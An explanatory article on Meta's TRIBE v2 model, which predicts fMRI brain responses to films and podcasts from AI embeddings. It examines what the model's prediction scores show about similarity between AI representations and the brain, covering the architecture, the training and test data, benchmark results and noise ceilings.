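# What TRIBE v2 shows about similarity between AI model representations and the human brain

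## Brain scans, AI embeddings and four meanings of "similarity"

When a person watches a film and an artificial intelligence (AI) model processes the same film, the numbers inside the model can be used to partly predict what a brain scanner will record from the person. Does it follow that AI models represent the world as brains do?

TRIBE v2, which Meta released on 26 March 2026, is a recent and unusually large case. It uses the internal activity of three existing AI models, one each for video, sound and text, to predict how the brain responds to a film, a podcast or a sentence. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained and tested it on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes the result as "a digital twin of human neural activity". How much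 its success shows about similarity depends partly on what the scans measure, how the prediction works and what "similar" means. Researchers use the word in at least four ways.

### What a brain scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the changes in blood oxygen that occur when active neurons use energy and the blood supply to that part of the brain responds. The signal is therefore an indirect measure of neural activity, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. It lags the activity by seconds, so d'Ascoli and colleagues shift their recordings by five seconds to line them up with the film.

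A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Researchers often project the voxels onto a modelled brain surface made up of points called vertices. Even a voxel of about one cubic millimetre contains roughly one to two million neurons and other cells, according to *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*. Because each voxel combines so many cells, and neurons signal to one another within milliseconds, fMRI cannot show which neurons fired or in what order.

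Better scanners would not remove every limit. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes experiments on monkeys that combined fMRI with electrodes. In some cases the blood response stayed just as strong after the neurons had stopped firing, because the area was still receiving and processing input. The paper concludes that the signal reflects an area's input and internal processing more than its output. It is also hard to tell from the signal whether activity is driven by the senses or by feedback from higher areas, and excitation and inhibition may be confused. Two quite different patterns of neural activity can therefore look alike in a scan.

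Researchers disagree about how much the fMRI signal can mislead. A team in Munich and Erlangen measured oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary fMRI signal. In about 40% of cases, a raised signal went with reduced activity, according to the Technical University of Munich's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025). A 2026 reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of that mismatch to noise in the oxygen estimates, finding that 77.2% of the voxels could not be reliably classified either way. TRIBE v2 predicts the blood-oxygen signal itself, so the dispute doesn't affect its scores, but it does affect whether a good score can be read as a match with neural activity.

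### Embeddings, encoding models and correlation

An AI model of the kind used here turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new embedding from the previous one. For example, each layer of the video model in TRIBE v2 produces 1,280 numbers for every half-second of film. A single number in the list may not correspond to anything a person could name. The model learns to produce its embeddings while training on another task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and that training uses no brain data.

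An encoding model predicts brain responses from a description of the stimulus. The description may be labels a researcher wrote by hand (face present, face absent) or an embedding. A second component, the readout, translates the description into brain responses, and researchers fit it to recordings. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) similarly distinguishes a model of brain function, which is not trained on neural data, from a "mapping model", which links that model's features to the recordings. Both may contribute to a good prediction, and it takes further tests to tell how much each contributes.

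The commonest readout is linear: it predicts the response at each point of the brain as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Researchers show people a set of stimuli, give the same stimuli to the AI model, and look for the weights that fit best. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) chooses the table of weights W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

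‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X holds the embeddings, with one row per image, and Y holds the brain responses to those images. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the readout from fitting noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then test the weights on stimuli not used in the fitting. Otherwise a high score could come from memorisation, since a readout may have thousands of weights for every point in the brain.

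The usual score is the Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely two series rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. For predictions p and measurements m, with averages p̄ and m̄,

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Suppose a model predicts responses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four moments and the scanner records 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both series average 2.5. The products of the paired deviations add up to 3 and the squared deviations of each series add up to 5, so the correlation, r, is 3/5, or 0.6. Recordings of 20, 10, 40 and 30 would also give 0.6, because the correlation ignores scale and baseline. A high score therefore means that the model predicts the rises and falls well, but not necessarily their size. d'Ascoli and colleagues compute r over time for each person and brain area and call the average the encoding score. Because the recordings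 contain noise, no model can reach a score of 1.

### Four things "similar" can mean

Take any set of stimuli, the embeddings that an AI model gives them and the responses that a brain gives them. The two systems may be similar in any of these senses:

1. Shared information: some function of the embedding, however complicated, predicts the brain response.
2. Linear predictability: a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers is enough to predict it.
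3. Shared geometry: stimuli that lie close together in one system lie close together in the other.
4. Shared computation: both systems reach their representations by the same steps.

Shared information is a weak form of similarity. Even the raw pixels of a film have it in principle, since whatever a viewer's brain takes from the picture must be some function of the picture, but nobody would say that a video file represents the world as a brain does. TRIBE v2's scores support this sense of similarity most directly, because its readout is a neural network that can combine the embeddings in nonlinear ways.

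Linear predictability is stricter because an embedding can contain information that no weighted sum of its numbers can extract. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a brain area might respond only when the two are equal. The embedding then fully determines the response. But any weighted sum has the same average for equal pairs as for unequal ones, so the best linear readout does no better than a constant guess. Caucheteux and King (2022) argue in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* that the difference matters biologically, because a single neuron could pick out linearly readable information from its inputs, whereas information that isn't linearly readable would need several more layers of processing before the brain could use it.

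They then define a representation as linearly readable information, and *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* adopts the same definition. This convention is reasonable, but it makes "the model and the brain share representations" mean almost the same thing as "a linear readout predicts the brain". A reader who takes "representation" in a richer sense will think the experiment found more than it did. d'Ascoli and colleagues regard a strictly linear relation between AI and brain representations as already refuted, and give this as a reason for using a nonlinear readout.

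Geometry concerns the stimuli's relations to one another. Take three clips, of a face, a dog and a street, and measure how far apart their embeddings are. Then do the same for the brain responses, in two imaginary brains:

| Pair of clips | Distance in the embedding | Distance in brain A | Distance in brain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and dog | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Face and street | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Dog and street | 5 | 10 | 10 |

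Brain A has the same geometry as the embedding. Its distances are all twice as large, but the face is still much nearer to the dog than to the street. Brain B's geometry doesn't match the embedding's, because the face is next to the street.

A linear readout can predict brain activity even when the embedding's geometry differs from the brain's. Suppose one number in an embedding runs from 0 to 100 with the brightness of a clip, and another is 1 if the clip contains a face and 0 if it does not. A weighted sum that gives brightness no weight can perfectly predict a brain area that responds only to faces, even though distances in the embedding depend almost entirely on brightness. Matching geometry, however, does guarantee that a linear readout will work. If all the straight-line distances match up to a common scale, one set of points is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other at that scale,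 and a linear readout (with a constant added) will predict it. Shared geometry in this exact form is therefore a stronger claim than successful linear prediction. The TRIBE v2 paper's introduction describes a "striking convergence" between deep networks and the brain's "representational geometry" and offers that alignment as the reason linear prediction works, but successful linear prediction does not establish the convergence.

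The most demanding meaning of "similar" is shared computation. Two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and finish with identical lists, and two neural networks can likewise reach the same output in different ways. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies simple networks in which every layer only takes weighted sums. A change in one layer can cancel out a change in another, so what a network does and how its inner layers represent the input can vary independently. Strong linear prediction between two such networks did not show that they computed the same function.

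Some researchers have tried to compare the steps more directly. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* goes beyond a language model's embeddings to examine its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, and finds that different heads predict activity in different regions of the cortex. This is still a test of prediction, but it covers the model's operations and not just their results. It is hard to go much further with fMRI alone, because its signal takes seconds to develop, which blurs the order of the brain's own steps.

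### From word statistics to language models

Researchers were using linear readouts to predict brain responses before they had deep networks to work with. In 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues predicted fMRI responses to nouns from how those nouns occur in text. That same year Kendrick Kay and colleagues modelled the visual cortex's responses to photographs well enough to identify which photograph a person was looking at. In 2016 Alexander Huth and colleagues extended the approach to natural speech and mapped where in the cortex different meanings evoke a response.

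*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) was the turning point for vision because it used features that a network had learned. The team used electrodes, not fMRI, to record from 296 sites in the visual cortex of two macaques while the animals viewed nearly 6,000 images of objects. They also scored thousands of candidate networks on how well each sorted the images into eight categories and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the pathway that supports object recognition. Among networks tuned for categorisation, the two scores correlated at 0.78. The team then built a larger network that matched human performance on a range of recognition tasks. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the variation that is not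 noise) at the inferior temporal sites, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, an earlier visual area.

Only this network's final weights were fitted to neural data. The network predicted the neurons better than a hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of the category labels, so it did not succeed simply by telling categories apart. Yamins and colleagues also tested geometry and found that the network matched the inferior temporal cortex almost as closely as noise allowed. However, they took the distances from the network's fitted predictions of the neurons, so the weights could already have reshaped the geometry. *STSBench*, a paper on a neighbouring visual pathway, calls the work a landmark and notes that later studies matched early network layers to early visual areas and later layers to later ones.

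Language models were less obvious candidates for similarity to the brain than vision networks, whose layers loosely resemble the visual pathway. *Making sense of transformer success* points out that nothing specific in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was meant to imitate how the brain handles language. Caucheteux and King nonetheless found a relation between the models' embeddings and brain activity in 102 Dutch speakers. The participants read sentences one word at a time, once in an fMRI scanner and once under magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond timing. The researchers trained small transformers on Dutch Wikipedia, saved about 3,600 versions at different stages of training, and fitted a linear readout to each. The better a version predicted words from their context, the better its embeddings tended to predict the brain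 recordings.

The correlations were tiny. A middle layer of a typical trained model reached 0.048 on fMRI, averaged over the whole brain. Predicting one reader's responses from everyone else's reached only 0.060, so noise accounts for much of the gap between the model's score and a perfect correlation. Two other findings explain the word "partially" in the paper's title. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, still scored 0.019 on average. Among models trained to predict the next word, fMRI scores peaked when the models predicted 32% of words correctly, and were lower for the best ones, at 46%. Caucheteux and King suspect that predicting words is only part of what the brain does with language, so a model that specialises in it eventually becomes less similar to the brain.

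## How TRIBE v2 turns AI embeddings into predicted brain activity

Caucheteux and King fitted a linear readout to one language model at a time. TRIBE v2 combines three pretrained encoders with a much larger, nonlinear readout, which is the only part trained on brain recordings.

Suppose the input is 100 seconds of the sitcom *Friends*, which supplied many of the training hours, and consider the half-second that begins 40 seconds in.

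### From film clip to embeddings

Software first separates the clip into picture, sound and transcript. *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a guide to running the model from an outside project called the Brain Encoding Response Generator, describes the steps. The software extracts the soundtrack, and a speech-recognition tool called WhisperX identifies the words and when each is spoken. If the user supplies only a text file, the software first converts it to synthetic speech so that every word still has a time.

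Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta language model with about three billion weights, processes the transcript. It receives each word together with the 1,024 words before it. At 150 words a minute, that is about seven minutes of speech, so the embedding of a word in this half-second can reflect dialogue from well before the clip began. d'Ascoli and colleagues sum the embeddings of all the words that overlap the half-second. The sum includes more words when speech is fast and none during silence, so the text features also carry information about speech rate, which does not come from the language model's training.

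Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, receives the soundtrack in 60-second pieces. It produces 50 embeddings per second of audio, which the researchers resample to two per second to match the text. V-JEPA 2 giant, a Meta video model, receives 64 frames from the preceding four seconds, here seconds 36 to 40. It computes an embedding for each small patch of the picture, and the researchers average these over the whole image.

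That averaging keeps the data to a manageable size but discards most of the information about position. A face on the left of the screen and the same face on the right will have similar averages. Early visual areas are laid out like a map of the visual field, so d'Ascoli and colleagues expect the model's predictions to be less accurate there.

Each encoder now has one embedding per layer for every half-second. The paper gives their lengths as 2,048 numbers for text, 1,024 for sound and 1,280 for video. eugenehp's *TRIBE v2 — Rust Edition*, a programmer's conversion of the model Meta released, lists 3,072 for text, 1,024 for sound and 1,408 for video. The paper's text and video figures therefore do not describe the released model, but the method does not depend on these lengths.

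The researchers then reduce the number of layers by dividing each encoder's layers into groups and averaging the embeddings within each group, which they say retains both low-level and high-level information. However, the released model appears to leave out the lower half of every encoder. The configuration file that Meta posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, specifies layers from the middle of each encoder to the last, and the converted weights have two groups. Earlier studies matched early network layers to early visual areas, so this may be a second reason to expect weaker predictions in those areas.

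Up to this point no weight has been fitted to a brain. The three encoders are frozen, and the averaging follows fixed rules.

### The trained readout

The readout first compresses the embeddings. With two groups of layers, the text features have 6,144 numbers per half-second, the sound features 2,048 and the video features 2,816. For each modality, a trained layer of weighted sums reduces these to 384 numbers, which are then rescaled to a common range. The readout joins the three sets into 1,152 numbers. Training on brain recordings sets the weights in these sums, so the 384 numbers reflect whatever in the embedding helps predict the scans, rather than giving a neutral summary of what the AI model represents.

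A transformer then combines information across time. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each. It receives all 100 seconds at once, as 200 half-second steps with markers for their order, so it can relate the picture at one moment to a word spoken half a minute earlier. Averaging its output in pairs gives one set of numbers per second.

The transformer can also use later moments, because the configuration file turns off the setting that would restrict each step to the past. The sound features also contain information about the future, since Wav2Vec-BERT processes each 60-second piece as a whole, whereas the text and video embeddings contain only the past. With the five-second shift for the blood response, the picture at 40 seconds lines up with the scan at 45 seconds. To predict that scan, the transformer can use anything up to the end of the clip, 55 seconds after the scan.

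The model can use later parts of a film, which a viewer can only guess at. These could improve its predictions, for instance by clarifying an ambiguous line, or because the present and near future of a film resemble each other. The paper reports no version restricted to the past, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Look-ahead does not undermine the claim that the embeddings contain information about brain responses, but it makes the system a poor candidate for shared computation, since no brain could follow the same steps in real time.

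In the last stage, a separate output layer for each person in the training data predicts the response at every point of that person's brain as a weighted sum of the transformer's outputs. In the released model, all earlier stages are shared across people. (The paper also describes a person-specific signal at the transformer's input, but the configuration file disables it.) This arrangement works because the researchers first align everyone's scans to a standard brain, so each point is in roughly the same place in every person.

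A new person has no output layer, and the researchers solve this by training one more. With a probability of 0.1, they bypass the individual's layer during training and use an "unseen subject" layer, which must predict the response without knowing whose it is. What this layer learns follows from the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = (1/N) Σ (p − m)²

Here p and m are again the predictions and measurements, and the sum runs over all N combinations of moment and brain point. Suppose three people's responses to the same scene are 1, 2 and 6. A model that cannot distinguish between them must predict one value for all three. Predicting their average, 3, gives squared errors of 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14. This is the lowest possible total; predicting 2, for example, gives 17. The layer therefore tends to predict a group response. The *TRIBE v2* model card on Hugging Face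 describes the output as a prediction for the "average" subject, and the public download contains only this layer.

The loss has no penalty on large weights, unlike the loss used to fit the linear readouts described earlier. To avoid fitting noise, the researchers instead stop training once scores on held-back recordings no longer improve. They also standardise each point's signal within a scanning session, so the model does not learn the strength of the raw signal.

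To make the model work with silent films and podcasts, the researchers hide some of its inputs during training. They set each modality to zero with a probability of 0.3, and draw again if this would remove all three. For a clip with picture, sound and speech, all three inputs are kept only about 35% of the time. One is missing about 45% of the time, and two about 19%. *RABBiT* (2026), which presents a competing model for speech, ran TRIBE v2 on spoken stories with the video input set to zero. It notes that TRIBE v2's training included such input, but still optimised for having all modalities present.

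| Part of TRIBE v2 | Fitted to brain recordings? |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 and V-JEPA 2 | No |
| Averaging over words, image patches and layers | No (fixed rules) |
| Compression to 384 numbers per modality | Yes |
| Transformer | Yes |
| Output layers, including "unseen subject" | Yes |

The trained part is small compared with the encoders but large for a readout. Meta's file is 709 megabytes, or about 177 million weights at the usual four bytes each. Computing the embeddings took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors, while training the readout took about a day on one such processor.

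Freezing the encoders makes the result more informative about AI models, because the brain recordings cannot change the embeddings. But the transformer can compute combinations of features that none of the encoders computes, which is why the paper's comparison with a linear baseline matters.

### Training on 25 people, testing on 695

The brain recordings come from eight existing datasets. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on four in which a few people spent many hours in the scanner, and tested it on four in which many people spent a short time there.

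| Dataset | Stimuli | People | Hours of fMRI | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 | Training |
| BoldMoments | Three-second video clips | 10 | 61.9 | Training |
| Lebel2023 | Podcast stories | 8 | 85.8 | Training |
| Wen2017 | Silent video clips | 3 | 35.2 | Training |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Full-length films | 86 | 160.6 | Testing |
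| Le Petit Prince | Speech | 112 | 180.2 | Testing |
| Narratives | Spoken stories | 321 | 146.6 | Testing |
| Human Connectome Project | About an hour of film | 176 | 178.7 | Testing |

The training datasets contain 451.6 hours of data from 25 people, about 18 hours per person. The test datasets contain 666.1 hours from 695 people, a little under an hour per person. The researchers say they divided the data this way because training works better with a lot of data per person, and a reliable group response requires many people. They also held back some films and stories from each training dataset to check the model on new material. One passage in the paper gives 167 people for the Human Connectome Project, but the totals are correct only with 176.

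Many accounts nonetheless describe TRIBE v2 as trained on all 720 people. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* does so and cites the paper. The error probably comes from the abstract, in which d'Ascoli and colleagues mention "a unified dataset" of 720 subjects without separating training from testing. Meta's announcement makes the misreading easier by contrasting an earlier model "trained on" four people with the "more than 700 healthy volunteers" behind the new one. The Brain Encoding Response Generator's guide correctly lists 25 training participants in one paragraph but repeats the figure of 720 in another. The configuration file lists the participants by code, which confirms the figure of 25.

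In some tests, however, the researchers adapted the model to new people by fine-tuning it on half of each person's recordings, up to one hour. They trained for a single pass over those recordings, letting every weight of the readout change while keeping the encoders frozen.

Fine-tuning for so many people required a smaller output layer. Based on the paper's dimensions, a full layer for the brain surface has 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 23.6 million. The 321 people in Narratives would need about 7.6 billion. The researchers therefore split the average-person layer into two smaller tables of weights. Everyone shares the first, which reduces the transformer's output to 128 numbers, and each person has their own version of the second, with about 2.6 million weights. These fine-tuned models are separate from the model Meta released and from those used in the zero-shot tests, which use no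 data from the new people's scans.

The smaller training group makes the zero-shot tests more impressive, because the model was not trained on data from any of the 695 people tested. It also means that the "average" brain is based on few people. Only the Courtois NeuroMod recordings combine pictures, sound and speech, as a film with dialogue does, so the model was trained on all three together using data from only four people.

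The stimuli were also narrower than the publicity suggests. Meta's announcement includes images among the media shown to the volunteers, but none of the eight datasets consists of still images, and BoldMoments consists of clips chosen to include movement. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), which uses the model to generate artificial brain scans, had to turn each photograph into a motionless three-second video. The paper describes such videos as well outside what the model was trained on. The same applies to the simulated experiments in the TRIBE v2 paper that use photographs.

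### What changed from TRIBE v1, and the 70-fold figure

The first *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) already had most of this design, with the same three encoders, the same rate of two samples a second and a transformer of the same depth. TRIBE v2 mainly changes the people, the stimuli and the outputs.

| | TRIBE v1 | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in training | 4 | 25 |
| Training stimuli | *Friends* and films | Also short clips, silent videos and podcasts |
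| Predicted points | 1,000 brain areas | 20,484 surface vertices; 8,802 deeper voxels |
| Compressed numbers per modality | 1,024 | 384 |
| Layer for unseen people | No | Yes |

TRIBE v1 won the 2025 Algonauts competition to predict brain responses to films. Its entry combined 1,000 separately trained models and, for each brain area, gave more weight to the models that best predicted that area's responses in held-back recordings. The TRIBE v2 that Meta released is a single model. The v2 paper's main text attributes the win to "an earlier iteration". A caption in the paper credits TRIBE v2 instead, but the scores beneath it are those of the v1 entry.

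Meta's publicity gives a larger increase in predicted points than the paper does. Meta claims "a 70x resolution increase as compared to similar models" in its announcement, and The Decoder reports 70,000 voxels against 1,000 for TRIBE v1. The paper lists 20,484 vertices on the surface of the brain and 8,802 voxels in regions below it, for a total of 29,286 points. That is about 29 times as many as v1's 1,000 areas, or about 20 times as many counting only the surface.

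The two publicity figures are consistent, since 70,000 is 70 times 1,000, and they probably share a source. It is unclear where the 70,000 came from. Meta does not say which "similar models" it means or how it measures resolution. The current version of the paper is dated 7 May 2026, six weeks after the announcement, so an earlier draft may have used a different count. But the configuration file from the model's first upload already specifies the 20,484-point surface, and no figure in the paper produces a ratio of 70.

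Even 29,286 is more locations than one model predicts. The paper describes an output layer for either the brain's surface or its deeper regions, the code has separate training scripts for the two, and the released model covers only the surface. The deeper regions also include the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, so a correct prediction there cannot reflect local neural activity.

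The number of points also does not directly measure the detail in a predicted map. The researchers obtain each surface value by sampling the scan within three millimetres of the point. They also interpolate the recordings to one measurement per second, although the Courtois NeuroMod scanner took one only every 1.49 seconds. The model's output layer computes a weighted sum of the same 1,152 numbers for every point, so by the paper's dimensions each predicted map is a constant pattern plus a blend of at most 1,152 other fixed patterns. A finer surface would show these patterns more smoothly but would not add new ones.

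## Prediction tests on films and podcasts

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested TRIBE v2 on films, stories and podcasts in three ways. They gave it new material for the people whose scans had trained it, then new material and new people together, and finally new people after a short round of extra training. The scores differ a lot between these tests, partly because some compare the prediction with one person's noisy scan and others with an average of many scans.

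### Held-out films and stories

For the 25 training participants, d'Ascoli and colleagues used each dataset's own training and test split where it had one, and otherwise held out a random 10% of the films, stories or podcasts for testing. None of the test material overlapped with the training material.

As one would expect, predictions for podcasts were best in the temporal lobes, which process sound and speech, and predictions for video clips were best in the visual cortex. For *Friends* and the feature films, predictions were best in both regions and above chance across most of the cortex. Above chance means only that the correlation is higher than two unrelated series would produce by luck, and with a long enough recording even a very small correlation passes. Because fMRI measurements taken seconds apart resemble each other, the researchers kept only one per minute for this test to avoid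 counting the same evidence many times.

Scores in deeper regions, such as the hippocampus and thalamus, were a third to a half of those in the cortex, though still above chance in most areas. This may be because the embeddings contain less of what these regions respond to or because the scanner records their activity with more noise, and the scores alone do not show which.

A new episode of *Friends* also has the same actors, sets and voices as the episodes in the training data, so it is an easier test than one used for TRIBE v1.

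### The Algonauts 2025 competition

In the Algonauts competition, teams predict brain responses that only the organisers have. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) sets out the rules for the round that TRIBE v1 entered. Teams trained their models on almost 80 hours of films and television and the brain responses of four people who watched them. The organisers then picked the winners by how accurately they predicted responses to films unlike the training material, allowing each team up to ten submissions.

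TRIBE v1 came first of 263 teams, with an average correlation of 0.2146 against 0.2096 for the runner-up. In the v1 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues list a score for each of the six films, and one for a new season of *Friends* from an earlier phase of the competition:

| Material | TRIBE v1's score |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.320 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.260 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.245 |
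| *Passe-partout* | 0.232 |
| *World of Tomorrow* (cartoon) | 0.192 |
| *Planet Earth* (wildlife documentary) | 0.189 |
| Charlie Chaplin film (silent, black and white) | 0.169 |

On average, scores were a third lower on unfamiliar films than on a familiar series. The Chaplin film, which has no speech, still scored about half as high as *Friends*, so what the readout had learned also applied beyond sitcoms.

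A correlation of 0.21 means that the prediction, once suitably rescaled, accounts for less than 5% of the variance in the recording (0.21 squared is about 0.044). Much of the rest is noise that no model could predict.

The ranking is weak evidence about which design is best. TRIBE's lead over the runner-up was larger than the runner-up's lead over fifth place (0.0050 against 0.0041), as d'Ascoli and colleagues stress. But Scotti and Tripathy (2025) report in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that the runner-up reached 0.2125 with a submission that missed the deadline, and that their own team, which came fourth, would have reached 0.2117 with another hour. They attribute TRIBE's win to the way it combined its 1,000 models. Scores depended far more on the participant than on the model, with TRIBE v1's ranging from 0.172 to 0.238 across the four participants.

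The fourth-placed entry applied no nonlinear operations to the AI embeddings, so its predictions were weighted sums of them. It still scored 0.2085, or 97% of the winning score. This is evidence that brain responses can be predicted linearly from the embeddings, not just that the two share information. It isn't a clean comparison with TRIBE, because the team used five pretrained models, two of which already combine pictures with language or sound. Some of the nonlinear mixing that TRIBE does in its readout may have happened inside those models.

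TRIBE v2's scores on the same four people can't be compared with these, because for v2 the researchers removed slow drifts from the recordings. The model could otherwise have exploited those drifts, and the researchers report that removing them lowers the scores significantly.

### Predicting the group response of new people

The zero-shot tests use both people and material that are new to the model. The researchers ran the films and stories from the four test datasets through TRIBE v2, using its "unseen subject" layer, and correlated the output with the group response. For comparison, they correlated each participant's scan with the average of the other participants' scans.

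In all four datasets, the model's predictions correlated with the group response more strongly than most participants' own responses did. The difference was largest in the Human Connectome Project data, where the model's correlation was near 0.4, about twice the median participant's. This dataset used the strongest scanner (7 tesla, against 3 tesla for the others) and had the most people watching the same film, so its group response is the least noisy.

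Meta also claims in its announcement that the model makes zero-shot predictions for new languages. This claim is probably based on the Le Petit Prince dataset, which is multilingual, but d'Ascoli and colleagues report no separate scores by language.

For *RABBiT*, Omer Moussa and Mariya Toneva repeated part of the zero-shot test, using seven stories from Narratives and the English recordings of Le Petit Prince. Their own model, which takes only sound and is about 80 times smaller, did better than TRIBE v2 in auditory areas and in the language areas of the temporal lobe. Averaged over language areas, its lead was 0.10 on one story and 0.12 on one section of the audiobook. The two models were about equal in frontal language areas, and TRIBE v2 was better in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain's midline. TRIBE v2 was not at its best without video input, but the test shows that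 it misses much of the predictable response to speech. However, RABBiT's success is weaker evidence of similarity between unmodified AI models and the brain, because Moussa and Toneva adjusted their speech model to fit brain recordings.

### How a prediction can beat a real scan

The Decoder's article opens with the finding that TRIBE v2 often matched the typical response "better than any single person's scan". The article later explains that the paper's claim covers most participants, not all. Even when stated correctly, the result is easy to misread as near-perfect prediction.

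Suppose that everyone who watches a film shares one response in some brain area, and that this response has a variance of 1. Each person's scan adds noise with a variance of 24. "Noise" here covers head movement, heartbeat and scanner error, but also stray thoughts and anything in the person's reaction to the film that other people don't share. One scan then has a total variance of 25, and its correlation with the noise-free shared response is

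r = 1 / √(1 × 25) = 0.2

In the Human Connectome Project data, the median participant's scan correlates with the group response at roughly 0.2, so it accounts for about 4% of the variance in that response. A model that correlates at 0.4 has twice the correlation of a single scan, but it still accounts for only 16% of the variance (0.4²).

A fairer opponent would be an average of several scans. Averaging n scans leaves the shared response unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by n:

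| Scans in the average | Remaining noise variance | Correlation with the shared response | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.42 | 17% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.52 | 27% |
| 49 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 176 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 88% |

Given these numbers, scanning five people would estimate the group response better than the model does. The model could still save a laboratory money, since its predictions cost almost nothing, but that is a much more modest achievement than replacing the scanner.

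A very weak prediction can also match the group response better than a typical person's scan does. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, a version of RABBiT that covers the whole cortex had a correlation of 0.077 with the group response to four stories, compared with an average of 0.033 between one listener and the rest. The model's predictions accounted for about 0.6% of the variance in the group response.

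### The noise ceiling

To judge a score, one needs to know how high it could have been. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would reach, given the noise in the recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard formula for an average of n recordings:

ceiling = √[S / (S + N/n)]

S is the variance of the part of the response that repeats across recordings, and N is the variance of the noise in a single recording. The table uses the same calculation, so its third column also gives the noise ceiling for each average. A perfect model would score 0.2 against one person's scan and 0.94 against the average of 176 people's scans.

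*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains that the square root arises because only one side of the comparison, the scan, contains noise. When two people's scans are compared, both contain noise, so in the example they correlate at only 1/25, or 0.04, while a perfect prediction correlates with either scan at 0.2. A model can therefore score higher than the correlation between two people.

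The same model can score very differently against individuals and against a group. In the example, a model that correlates at 0.4 with the shared response would have an encoding score of only 0.08 against one person (0.4 × 0.2), though that would be 40% of the highest possible score for an individual.

Noise explains much less of the shortfall in TRIBE v2's score of 0.4 against the Human Connectome Project average. Dividing 0.4 by a ceiling of 0.94 raises it only to 0.43, which corresponds to 18% of the variance. The example is simplified, and the 0.4 is presumably an average over brain areas, some of which the model predicts much better than others. Still, unless the real noise is very different, a better model could predict most of what TRIBE v2 misses in this group response.

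The v2 paper does not report scores relative to a noise ceiling. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that the ceiling "is yet to be reached" because scores rise with more data, but they do not estimate it. Without an estimate, the low scores in deeper brain regions are hard to interpret. If the ceiling were 0.6 in a cortical area and 0.2 in the hippocampus, scores of 0.3 and 0.1 would be equally good, since each is half its ceiling.

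The v1 paper does give a normalised score. Each participant had watched two of the films, *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, twice. The researchers measured the correlation, ρ, between brain responses in the two viewings and calculated the ceiling as √[2/(1 + 1/ρ)]. On average, TRIBE v1's correlation was 0.54 of this ceiling, and it came close to the ceiling in auditory and language areas. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the result as capturing "54% of explainable variance". That is a mistake, because 0.54 is a ratio of correlations and the share of variance is its square, or about 29%.

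The normalised score of 0.54 could be too low or too high. The formula gives the ceiling for an average of two viewings, but d'Ascoli and colleagues do not specify whether they scored the model against averages or single viewings. For single viewings, the ceiling would be √ρ. If the two viewings correlated at 0.2, for example, the ceiling would be 0.45 instead of 0.58, and the score would rise from 0.54 to 0.70. However, people may respond differently to a film they have already seen. Maier and colleagues point out that such differences make the estimated ceiling too low, which makes the normalised score too high.

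Maier and colleagues find that the usual methods give only a lower bound on the ceiling when people differ from one another. They recommend reporting a range, from the raw score to the score divided by that lower bound. For TRIBE v2 on the Human Connectome Project, the range would be 0.40 to 0.43 in the worked example.

### Adapting the model with up to an hour of new data

The group response leaves out whatever is particular to one person. To predict individual responses, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned versions of TRIBE v2 on half of each person's recordings and tested them on the other half. Based on the average recording length, the training half was about 14 minutes per person in Narratives, 30 in the Human Connectome Project, 48 in Le Petit Prince and 56 in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database.

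Fine-tuning raised the encoding score in all four datasets. The fine-tuned model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person's data.

In this comparison, TRIBE v2 has both a nonlinear readout and prior training on 451.6 hours of other people's scans, while the linear model learns all its weights from an hour of data or less. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that the linear model also improves when it trains on many people, so the factor of two to four does not measure the value of the nonlinear readout alone.

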